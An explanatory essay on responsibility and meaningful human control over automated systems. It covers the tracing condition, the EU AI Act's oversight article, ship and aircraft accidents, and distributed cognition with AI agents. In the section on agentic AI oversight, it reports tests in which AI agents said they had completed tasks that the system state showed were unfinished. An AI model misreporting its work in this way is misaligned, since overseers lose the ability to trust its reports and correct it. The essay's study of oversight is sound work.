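The tracing condition develops the idea that the mechanism must be one's own. Philosophers ordinarily speak of tracing when someone is responsible now because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases with several people and a machine. They require that among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there is at least one person who:

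- (a) understands, or is in the position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- (b) understands, or is in the position to understand, that other people could fairly blame or praise them for the system's effects, given their role.

Part (a) is technical and can be very demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous drone. These considerations include the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the laws of war in the place where it will be used, how much supervision it needs, whether the staff can switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Part (b) is moral, because a general might know all of this and still not feel responsible for what the drone does.

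### One person or several?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires "at least one human agent" who satisfies both (a) and (b). This is how they explain their earlier wording, "one or more relevant human persons", which on its own might allow each member of a group to hold only part of the understanding. Others may understand the system too, but their partial knowledge can't replace that one person's. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to weapons, they say that one person must satisfy both parts "at the same time". This clearly rules out splitting the parts between an engineer who understands the machine and an officer who expects to answer for it.

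The choice of wording affects which arrangements pass:

| Arrangement | If several people may share the understanding | If one person must have it all | If one person must be in the position to have it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer knows the system's limits and expects to answer for it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Programmers know the limits, and commanders expect to answer | Passes | Fails | Passes only if one of them could have grasped the other part |
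| Two engineers each know half the limits, and both expect to answer | Passes | Fails | Passes if either could have learned the other half |

The last column depends on what "in the position to understand" means, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how easy the understanding has to be to acquire. The recorder who always added 17 to the compass reading had a deviation table aboard and could have asked a colleague to explain it, so he was in the position to understand the correction even while he was getting it wrong. In the invented hospital case, either group of staff could have telephoned the other, but neither had a particular reason to. If being able to telephone is enough, the hospital's system meets the condition even though the patient dies.

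This makes the phrase more useful for assigning blame than for preventing harm. We often blame people for what they could easily have found out, as with John, who threw away the treadmill's booklet. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is also meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and someone who could have understood a danger but didn't is not in a position to prevent it.

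### The programmers and the commanders

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody intends to misuse a weapon, but there is arguably a responsibility gap because no individual satisfies both parts of the tracing condition. The weapon's programmers know its limits very well, but they don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that military commanders will make those decisions properly. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience and overestimate the weapon.

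Suppose the weapon often mistakes farm tools for rifles in poor light, and a commander sends it out at dusk and it kills people carrying farm tools. A programmer who knew about the problem might have prevented the deaths by telling the commander. The commander would then have met both parts of the condition, and so would a programmer who realised that people could fairly blame her for keeping quiet. This is why the proposed remedies include better training as well as new rules about liability.

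It is less clear that nobody is to blame. Somebody presumably decided to issue the weapon to commanders who had not learned its limits. If that official knew or should have known that the commanders would overestimate it, responsibility may trace back to that decision, much as the drunk driver's traces back to his drinking. The official need not understand the weapon. A system can therefore fail the tracing condition because somebody was at fault, so failing it doesn't prove that there is a responsibility gap. The case for a gap is stronger if the official had good reason to think the training was adequate.

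Mark Roorda argued that NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets could keep autonomous weapons under control, because a commander who used one in unsuitable conditions would clearly be culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replied that we cannot assume commanders will be able to assess a complicated weapon just because the procedures require them to.

### The pilot's duty to check

The other case is an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which coordinates with nearby aircraft to keep them apart. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to it. The pilot can override it, and sometimes should, for example when the pilot of the other aircraft has obviously overridden theirs.

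Van den Hoven had argued in earlier work that someone in this position must check his working environment before he enters it, or have others inspect it for him, to find out whether it will let him do what he ought to do. Suppose a faulty display hides from the pilot that the other aircraft is ignoring its system. Once the two aircraft are on a collision course, he cannot act on something he cannot see. But if he skipped an ordinary preflight check that would have revealed the fault, his responsibility traces back to that omission.

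A pilot cannot check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, most of whom he never meets. If the pilot has done his part and the equipment still fails, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that responsibility may trace back to others, including designers who did not properly understand their own system. They add that designers must not make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to do their own checks.

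This case seems to require much less understanding from any one person. The pilot doesn't understand the whole aircraft, and perhaps no engineer does either. Responsibility passes along the chain to whoever neglected their own part. That works when each person knows what the others rely on them for, but the programmers and the commanders didn't know this.

It also works only if somebody has neglected something. An engineer might know that the system is slow to detect gliders, while a planner at the airline knows that a new route crosses an area popular with glider pilots. If both do their jobs well and neither has reason to contact the other, nobody in the chain ends up responsible. If one person had been required to understand both the system and its use, the airline might have discovered the danger before the first flight.

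### Why can a machine share the deciding but not the understanding?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply guidance control to machines by drawing on Clark and Chalmers's idea that the mind extends beyond the brain. If Otto's notebook can be part of how he remembers, an autonomous weapon can be part of the mechanism through which a commander decides and acts. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still look for understanding in an individual human being. If deciding can be spread across people and machines, understanding might be too.

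A good reply to the charge of inconsistency is that, in the theory of guidance control, the mechanism has always been distinct from the person who owns it, so extending the mechanism doesn't add owners. The extended mind thesis also centres on one person, so it supports the idea of shared understanding much less than Hutchins's work does.

Part (b) also seems to require an individual. A commander who knows that others may blame him has a reason to be careful, but his knowledge gives the programmers no such reason. And when two people each know a different fact, as with the two weights in the cockpit, nobody can learn what the facts show together until somebody compares them.

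Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person might sometimes play the notebook's role. If a commander can always reach a particular programmer and rightly trusts her answers, then by their standard some of her knowledge may count as his. Two people would then together meet the requirement that one individual understand the system. The requirement also implies that, if no individual can understand a large AI system well enough, every such system is outside meaningful human control, including any that a competent team runs safely. Navigation teams are weak evidence that a team can run a system safely when no member understands all of it, because an experienced quartermaster can usually explain all of a position fix.

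There is a stronger case that an individual must have a sense of being answerable than that he must have the technical understanding himself. A commander who knows enough to ask whether a weapon is safe to use at dusk can rely on someone else's technical understanding, but he cannot rely on someone else's sense of being answerable in the same way.

### Later versions of the condition

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) still require moral and technical understanding in "at least one relevant human agent". They also say that everyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system's design, deployment or use should be aware, when making it, that they are responsible for it. Investigators should also be able to readily trace any consequence of the system's actions back to the human decisions that led to it. They acknowledge that this may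 be more demanding than the original condition. A ship's log would not fully satisfy it, because it does not always show which sailor took a bearing.

They also hold that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. By this principle, the army in the weapons case was wrong to give commanders authority over a machine they could not assess. Blaming only the commanders afterwards would make them scapegoats.

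In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) restates the tracing condition in terms of roles. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must have mental and physical capacities suited to their role and be adequately aware of that role and its responsibilities. The technical understanding required can therefore vary by role, since a driver and a designer need to understand different things about the same car.

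Veluwenkamp mainly argues that, to meet the tracking condition, a system should follow the reasons that really count in favour of an action, which may differ from the motives of the person in charge. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motive for taking it but no good reason. This view creates a difficulty with another of the 2018 cases, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants, and that he is plainly culpable. On Veluwenkamp's view, the weapon would apparently fail the tracking condition, though the commander would be no less to blame.

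*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method for automated driving that estimates how far each person in the chain can exert meaningful control and produces a score for the system. The method could show that everyone's control is weak, but because it assesses people one at a time, it may miss a danger that becomes apparent only when two people's knowledge is combined. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) keeps the original requirement that at least one human understands the system or is able to.

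What counts as understanding is still unsettled. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) asks whether it is enough to know how a system usually behaves or one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and says the framework is deliberately vague so that it can suit different settings. An example from the 2018 paper shows how much can depend on the answer. A program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and gets every new picture right, but only because the wolves were mostly photographed in snow. Someone who knows its record would trust it to identify a husky in snow unless they also know that it relies on the snow.

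Kozlovski also discusses Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant named April on the advice of an accredited AI system. Herbert has good reason to trust the system, but it is biased against Black women. He can explain why he followed the advice but not why the system gave it, so he seems neither blameworthy nor able to answer properly for the decision. An explanation from the system might help him, but there may be no short list of reasons if thousands of variables each contributed slightly. Santoni de Sio himself wrote in 2024 that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

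AI agents make the problem harder because they take so many small steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. Each decision to decline a meeting is reasonable, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, because their requests tend to come at short notice. She would object to the pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single decision, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

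Baum and colleagues propose that she set out in advance the agent's purposes and limits, what it should weigh and when it must consult her, then inspect the results and revise the instructions. If a student loses supervision, Baum and colleagues would ask whether her instructions and inspections were adequate to her role, not whether she foresaw the particular refusal. She owes an answer even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions.

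They argue that this closes the responsibility gap. It closes the gap for answerability, which they, like Duff, distinguish from blame. There may still be nobody to blame if she took every reasonable precaution.

Inspections also have to reveal what the agent did. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the computer system showed they had not. Someone who reads only the agent's reports is then much like a pilot who compares two dials set from the same card. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using an agent for high-risk work if they cannot properly inspect its conduct.

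### What the EU asks overseers to understand

EU law contains a requirement similar to part (a). Article 14 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee them "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to monitor the systems' operation, including for anomalies. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

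Overseers therefore don't need to know everything about a system's inner workings, but the provider must enable them to understand the system. The article doesn't specify whether one overseer must understand all the relevant limits or several can divide them. Unlike part (b), it also doesn't require overseers to recognise that others may hold them responsible. Baum and colleagues suggest that, for agents, the performance problems an overseer has to detect should include patterns across many actions, such as the declined meetings.

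As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the date as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. It lists delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to the programmers and commanders. It would cover Herbert's hiring system, but until December 2027 Article 14 does not oblige the supplier to make the system's limits understandable to him.

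## Who is held responsible when a ship or an aircraft goes wrong?

Unlike the EU's rule on overseers, the rules for warships and aircraft make one person responsible for the craft, no matter how the crew divides the knowledge needed to run it.

### One post, whatever its holder knows

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility*, a US Navy commanding officer's responsibility for his or her command "is absolute" unless a competent authority relieves the officer of it or other regulations provide otherwise. A captain can delegate the details of a job but stays responsible for the safety and efficiency of the whole command, and is supposed to have authority to match. The rule's chapter of Navy Regulations, *The Commanding Officer*, also covers aircraft commanders and anyone standing the command duty, so the responsibility comes with the post.

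Under the US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency, the pilot may break the general flying rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the regulator a written report if asked. The pilot can therefore owe an explanation for a decision that nobody thinks was wrong. Duff distinguishes this responsibility to answer from blame.

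Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an airline captain has full authority over the other crew members and their duties, whether or not he holds the certificates to do their jobs himself. When airliners still carried flight engineers, a captain could be in charge of an engineer whose panel he was not qualified to operate.

These are role responsibilities, and even an "absolute" one does not make a captain guilty of a crime whenever his ship is damaged. To convict an officer of dereliction of duty, a military prosecutor has to show that the officer had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed in it deliberately or through neglect. The prosecutor does not have to show that the officer foresaw the accident.

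### Training the crew as a unit

A captain who answers for everyone's work needs to find out what the others know. In December 1978, the captain of a United Airlines flight circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) faulted him for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond when the other two men in the cockpit mentioned it. It also faulted those two for either not grasping how serious the shortage was or not getting their concern across.

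Accidents like this led airlines to introduce crew resource management, which is training in how a crew communicates, divides work and makes decisions. The FAA's guidance on it treats the crew as a team rather than a set of individually competent pilots, so trainers chose the same unit of analysis as Hutchins. Junior pilots practise pressing a concern when the captain ignores it, and captains practise asking for information and listening to the answer.

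Crew resource management training leaves the captain in charge but makes collecting the crew's knowledge part of his job. A captain who brushes off a warning has therefore failed at that job, even if he did not understand the danger. The other crew members have a duty to speak up. Ships' officers have similar training, called bridge resource management.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its satellite antenna came apart. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) suggests that somebody may have stumbled over the cable, which ran across the open roof of the bridge, while lowering the flags.

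Without satellite signals, the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not allow properly for wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed two small codes, "DR" and "SOL", on a screen three inches high. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the watch officers all understood the codes but testified that they had not seen them. About 33 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

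The autopilot kept its own estimate of the ship's position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33½ hours, or about 940 metres an hour, so a comparison with its true position would have set off the alarm in roughly 13 minutes. But the autopilot used the same compass and speed log as the GPS receiver and regularly reset its estimate to the receiver's position, so it was in effect comparing an estimate with a copy of itself. The fixes on the paper chart and the map on the radar screen also depended on the GPS, so they agreed too, just as two airspeed dials agree when both are set from the same wrong card.

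Three companies each knew part of the reason. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to mark dead-reckoned positions as invalid but to send them under the same label as satellite positions. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank data or none. According to an NTSB letter about the accident (1997), STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to detect the invalid marking. The company had heard that a separate radio system, Loran-C, would back up the GPS, but nobody told it that the receiver would fall back on dead reckoning, as Majesty Cruise Line had configured it to do. A conversation between the three companies might well have exposed the problem before the ship sailed.

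On the last evening, people on and near the ship also had enough clues between them to discover the error. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. Glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye. The target was a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. He told the master (the ship's captain) that he had detected the buoy on radar, but he told neither the master nor the second officer, who took over at 20:00, that he had been unable to confirm it.

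The lookouts then reported a yellow light and several high red lights. Nantucket has radio towers with red lights, but ships in the traffic lanes are generally too far away to see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. At 20:42 the crew of a fishing boat tried and failed to tell a cruise ship by radio that it was in an area where large cruise ships were rare. The master twice asked the second officer whether he had seen the next buoy. The second officer had not, but said he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. The master later said he had not checked the position himself because of his officers' reports of the buoys and the map on the radar screen, which was wrong.

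In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on automation, poor design and procedures, the second officer's failure to act on several cues, and Majesty Cruise Line's failure to train its officers. It repeated the finding about training to the cruise line in a *Safety Recommendation* (1997). The second officer had received three weeks of training on the job, with no exam. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought any, and no international rule required it to. The NTSB cannot punish anyone, but Majesty Cruise Line released the second officer after the accident.

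Lützhöft and Dekker think the NTSB relied too much on the idea that the officers should have tried harder. They ask instead why each action made sense to the person at the time. Their explanation is convincing for the chief officer, because a radar target appeared when and where he expected the buoy. It is less convincing for the second officer's false report. They suggest that he may have treated passing the buoy's supposed position as passing the buoy. But the master had asked whether he had *seen* it, and he knew that he had not. He had access to clues and the knowledge to interpret them, two of the things Seifert and Hutchins think a person needs to detect an error. His false answer also deprived the master of a clue.

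### The John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. According to the Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw at 05:19 that the helmsman was having trouble steering while also controlling the speed. He ordered the team to give the speed control to a second sailor at the neighbouring station, the lee helm. During the change, somebody also transferred the steering, and nobody noticed.

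The transfer centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it one to four degrees to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to turn left. He could not correct this and reported that he had lost steering, although it worked the whole time from a different station. Sanchez ordered the ship to slow down, but the two throttles were no longer linked and the lee helmsman reduced only the left one. The right propeller kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which tightened the turn. The destroyer crossed in front of the tanker at about 05:24.

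The Royal Majesty's officers could have found their mistake by pooling what they knew, but the McCain's bridge team probably could not. According to the US Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), nobody on the bridge, including the captain and his deputy, had proper training in operating the console during a steering failure. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* explains that the lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. Soule points out in a blog post that sailors could qualify for the job without showing that they could transfer control between stations. It is unclear who moved the steering, because both the lee helmsman and a supervisor said they had been trying to move only the speed control.

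According to the NTSB's findings on the collision, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control, and the design of the touch-screen system made errors more likely. The console also had an emergency button that would have restored the steering and probably prevented the collision. Its designers presumably knew what the button did, but nobody on the bridge pressed it.

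Three of Sanchez's officers had advised him to post the Sea and Anchor Detail, the kind of larger, more experienced team that Hutchins studied on the Palau, before entering the strait. Sanchez scheduled it for 06:00 to give his tired crew more rest, but the ship entered the busy channel at 05:20.

The former commanding officer of the USS John S. McCain pleaded guilty at a special court-martial in May 2018 to dereliction of duty contributing to the deaths in the ship's collision. He was charged with failing to ensure safe navigation, set a proper watch, take control when a system failed, and follow standing orders (Navy Times, *Former McCain CO sentenced at court martial for fatal collision*, 2018). He was sentenced to a reprimand and the loss of $2,000 a month for three months (US Navy, *Special and General Courts-Martial Results for May 2018*, 2018). Under the plea agreement, prosecutors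 withdrew charges of negligent homicide and hazarding a vessel. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a chief petty officer, Jeffery Butler, pleaded guilty to dereliction at a separate court-martial.

In court, Sanchez admitted that he could have ended the confusion by ordering a separate station at the back of the ship to take over steering. The helmsman was 18 and had not been properly trained on the steering system. "I did not set the conditions for him to succeed," Sanchez told the judge, according to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*. "That's my job."

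In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the bridge team's errors as contributing factors. In its own statement, the Navy blamed the collision primarily on "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance".

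Sanchez's conviction and the NTSB's finding are compatible, because the court-martial had to decide whether one officer had neglected his duties, while the NTSB was looking for what had caused the accident. But a court-martial can try only individuals, so it could not have convicted the Navy of poor oversight, and the Navy itself decided which individuals to charge. The Navy did act above the level of the ship, removing Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin from command of the Seventh Fleet within days of the accident and citing a loss of confidence in his ability to command. Removal is a serious penalty for an admiral, but it does not require proof of an offence.

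Sanchez's plea is also weak evidence of what a full trial would have found. One lawyer told Task & Purpose that the Navy had saved face and the commander had kept his retirement.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor made the aircraft's nose seem dangerously high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

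Boeing added MCAS, software that adjusted the horizontal part of the tail, because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two different kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and increased the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped one of the two signals, so a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the air could trigger MCAS. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If the pilots corrected the tail and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could activate again.

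Knowledge of the redesign was spread across Boeing and the FAA, which had to approve the aircraft. The main accounts are a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, and the Justice Department's 2021 agreement with Boeing.

| Group or person | What they knew |
|---|---|
| Boeing engineers working on MCAS | How the redesign worked; one asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could be a problem |
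| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | He approved the redesign, but told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor |
| Boeing's chief technical pilot, who dealt with the FAA on training | He learned that MCAS worked at low speed only after asking the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual |
| FAA flight-test staff | They knew about the redesign |
| FAA certification engineers and the group that set training requirements | They told the inspector general they had not known about it |
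| Airline pilots | Boeing explained MCAS to them only after the first crash |

Information also failed to pass from one crew to the next. The night before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flying the same aircraft met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail. Indonesian investigators found that the maintenance log did not mention this step or the stall warning that had continued through the flight. The next day's crew took off without knowing how the earlier pilots had dealt with the fault.

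The House committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual over the certification, the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner. They accused him of hiding the change from the FAA after he found out about it. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had kept him in the dark, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

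The case against the company took much longer. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop a charge of conspiring to defraud the government if Boeing met certain conditions. In 2024 they decided it had not, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. Prosecutors then made another deal, worth $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, under which Boeing would avoid a conviction. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge at their request, although he wrote that he did not think dismissal served the public interest. Relatives of the dead asked an appeals court to revive the case.

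The prosecution of Boeing ended in 2025 without a conviction of the company or anyone who worked there. In civil court, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian crash. It dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019.

An aircraft in flight has a pilot in command, but no rule gave anyone at Boeing comparable responsibility for the design of the MAX. The chief project engineer came closest because he had approved the redesign, but if his testimony is right, he did not understand one of its most dangerous features. Whether the MAX would have met the tracing condition depends on whether it is enough that he could have asked his engineers about it.

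### Sharing knowledge or joining it up

No authority in these cases held anyone responsible merely because a group collectively had the relevant knowledge. The NTSB faulted the Royal Majesty's second officer for failing to act on cues he had received himself. Sanchez admitted neglecting duties he knew he had. Even the charge against Boeing depended on particular people. Prosecutors argued that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and that Boeing was responsible for what they did at work. They did not argue that the company knew MCAS was dangerous because its departments knew all the facts between them.

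The outcomes fit better with a duty to get knowledge to the people who need it, although nobody described it that way. The NTSB criticised Majesty Cruise Line for not making sure that its officers understood the equipment, and the Navy for its poor oversight of training. Both criticisms hold if managers could have done more to help the people on the bridge learn what they needed to know, even if no one at headquarters knew about a loose cable or a confusing console.

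A shareholders' lawsuit against Boeing's directors is a clearer example. Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention. The shareholders claimed that Boeing's board had no such system for aircraft safety, and in September 2021 a judge allowed the claim to proceed. The directors could not defeat it by saying they hadn't known about the flaw in MCAS, because they were accused of failing to set up a way to hear about such flaws. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, without admitting fault. The case illustrates the duty but doesn't establish that the directors broke it, because the judge had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true.

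The duty to combine what a crew knows has limits. On the McCain, combining the bridge team's knowledge would not have been enough, because they did not know how the console worked. They needed to be taught, and that duty belonged partly to people ashore. The Royal Majesty's master tried to collect information by repeatedly calling or visiting the bridge and asking about both buoys, but one officer did not mention his doubt and another gave a false answer. The master could have asked how they had identified the buoys, or checked the Loran-C himself, which after the grounding showed the correct position. But a person can make reasonable efforts to combine a crew's knowledge and still fail, and failure becomes more likely as more people and companies are involved.

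*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable. An operator types the wrong number and a machine blows up. Most people blame him, but then some wiser people blame the managers and designers instead. The managers and designers protest that they did not know the consequences and had deadlines to meet, and the wiser people do not know what to say. A duty to combine what different people know gives the wiser people part of a reply, because they can ask what the managers did to find out. But they would still have to say how much investigation was reasonable before anyone knew there would be an accident.

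### Answering for what one could not know

If a captain's responsibility is absolute, he may suffer for something he had no way of knowing. This seems unfair for the same reason as blaming John for pressing an unmarked treadmill button. Sanchez's case is troubling because the Navy punished him even though it was partly to blame for his ignorance of the console. His lawyer argued that the Navy and Congress had sent him to sea with about 300 sailors instead of 339, and that with a full crew he would not have had to put off the Sea and Anchor Detail to let people sleep.

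The usual reply is that an officer accepts command knowing that he will have authority over everyone aboard and will answer for whatever happens to them. The rule also gives him a strong reason to look for problems, since he can't use ignorance as an excuse. And it gives other people somebody to question, when they might have nobody if everyone in the organisation could point to someone else. Karen Doyon, whose son died on the McCain, asked what Sanchez had been thinking when he failed to sound the collision alarm.

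Accepting a post can justify some consequences better than others. An officer who takes command can fairly expect to answer for an accident, and perhaps to lose his command over it, even if he did nothing wrong. But it is hard to see how agreeing to be blamed could make him blameworthy. If he did everything that anyone could reasonably ask, a reprimand would condemn him for a fault he did not have, even if he had agreed in writing to accept blame. Duff's objection to convicting a person who could not have known she was polluting a river applies here too.

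The reply also assumes that the captain had the authority to match his responsibility. Sanchez could decide when to post the Sea and Anchor Detail, and he could have asked who on his bridge knew how to transfer the steering, but he could not hire the missing sailors or redesign the console. His officers had advised him to bring in a stronger team, and he did not need to understand the console to know that. Blaming him for the watch he set is therefore easier to defend than blaming him for the whole collision, and the offence he pleaded guilty to was closer to the first.

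## How well do ships and cockpits model AI systems?

Boeing's engineers could explain MCAS, and the designers of the John S. McCain's console presumably knew how to transfer the steering, but their knowledge did not reach the pilots and sailors in time. When an AI model goes wrong, there may be no expert who can explain how it works, because engineers write the program that trains it but not the procedures it learns.

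How much this matters depends on what one compares with the ship's bridge. It could be the people, documents and tools around an AI model, or a team of AI agents that divide up a task. It could also be the inside of a single neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculations whose settings a training program adjusts until the network gives good answers. The chart, the log and the plotter have different counterparts in each:

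| On the ship | Around an AI model | In a team of AI agents | Inside one neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, where the results come together | Specifications, code and project files | Files in a shared workspace | The running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to |
| Bearing log | Version history, test results, meeting transcripts | Messages and transcripts | None, unless researchers save the numbers |
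| Plotter, who combines and judges the readings | The person who reviews the output and decides whether to use it | An agent that runs and tests the combined work | Later layers combine earlier results, but nobody judges them |

A ship's plotter who distrusts a bearing can ask for it again, and a person reviewing an AI model's work can similarly ask the model to redo it. Inside the model's neural network, however, each layer passes on whatever its arithmetic produces, without any such check.

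### People and tools around a model

*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) applies Hutchins's ideas to people who supervise machinery from a distance. Its main example is a port where AI systems schedule ships, cranes and cargo. In one scenario, bad weather makes several ships arrive together, and separate AI systems rearrange the docking in ways the human operators cannot follow. The operators may then override a plan they only half understand. In another, the AI keeps giving work to a crane because of its good record, although the crane has recently worn down. The outdated record stays in place until somebody corrects it, as a misplaced speed bug does in a cockpit.

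Jacobsen and colleagues suggest letting operators inspect and challenge what the AI has stored. This seems sensible, but they used illustrative scenarios and did not observe a working port.

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of four members of a scientific team that kept its notes, data definitions and specifications in a repository shared by people and AI agents. Before the analysis began, an agent would ask the team questions one at a time. One question drew different answers from three people, which exposed a disagreement the team could then discuss, much as a large triangle formed by three bearings on a chart exposes a bad bearing. But the reasons for a decision often stayed in the conversation and never entered the repository, so a colleague who took over the work could see what the agent had produced but couldn't always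 tell why.

Lindley and colleagues also studied seven members of a machine-learning team, who said that agents increased the amount of code and analysis and so widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. In the researchers' own repository, which held 186 meeting transcripts, written goals sometimes went out of date while agents still consulted them first. An old statement of goals may look exactly like a current one, whereas an old navigation fix is easy to recognise because the team replaces it every three minutes.

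These studies are small and rely on interviews, observed sessions and the researchers' own experience. They give good reason to doubt that a shared record alone produces shared understanding, but they do not measure how much anyone understood.

In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. Perhaps nobody checked those results, but the researchers may have checked them privately, or the observers may have fallen behind. One team decided not to use AI to design its experiment. Members of another team struggled to follow an AI-drafted summary because it was full of unexplained acronyms.

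The pilot study had no comparison teams working without AI, so it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a tight deadline. Sankaran and Banerjee also mention distributed cognition only in passing. Their results are evidence about how teams working with AI behave, but they do not test Hutchins's framework.

Several other recent papers borrow the framework without adding new observations:

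- Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026), in *Channels and Substrates*, use it to describe people analysing data with gestures, headsets and wall displays, and reanalyse published systems in its terms. They also repeat the common claim that no one on a navigation team has all the knowledge needed, which is hard to square with the experienced quartermaster who has done every job.
- Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, makes the interaction between a person and an AI system the unit of analysis for creative work. The argument is a synthesis of earlier theories.
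- *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses "distributed" mainly as a label for what students do with AI, as opposed to what they do alone.
- *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) draws on the related theory of joint cognitive systems. It treats people and AI as one unit of analysis but reserves the final decision for people.

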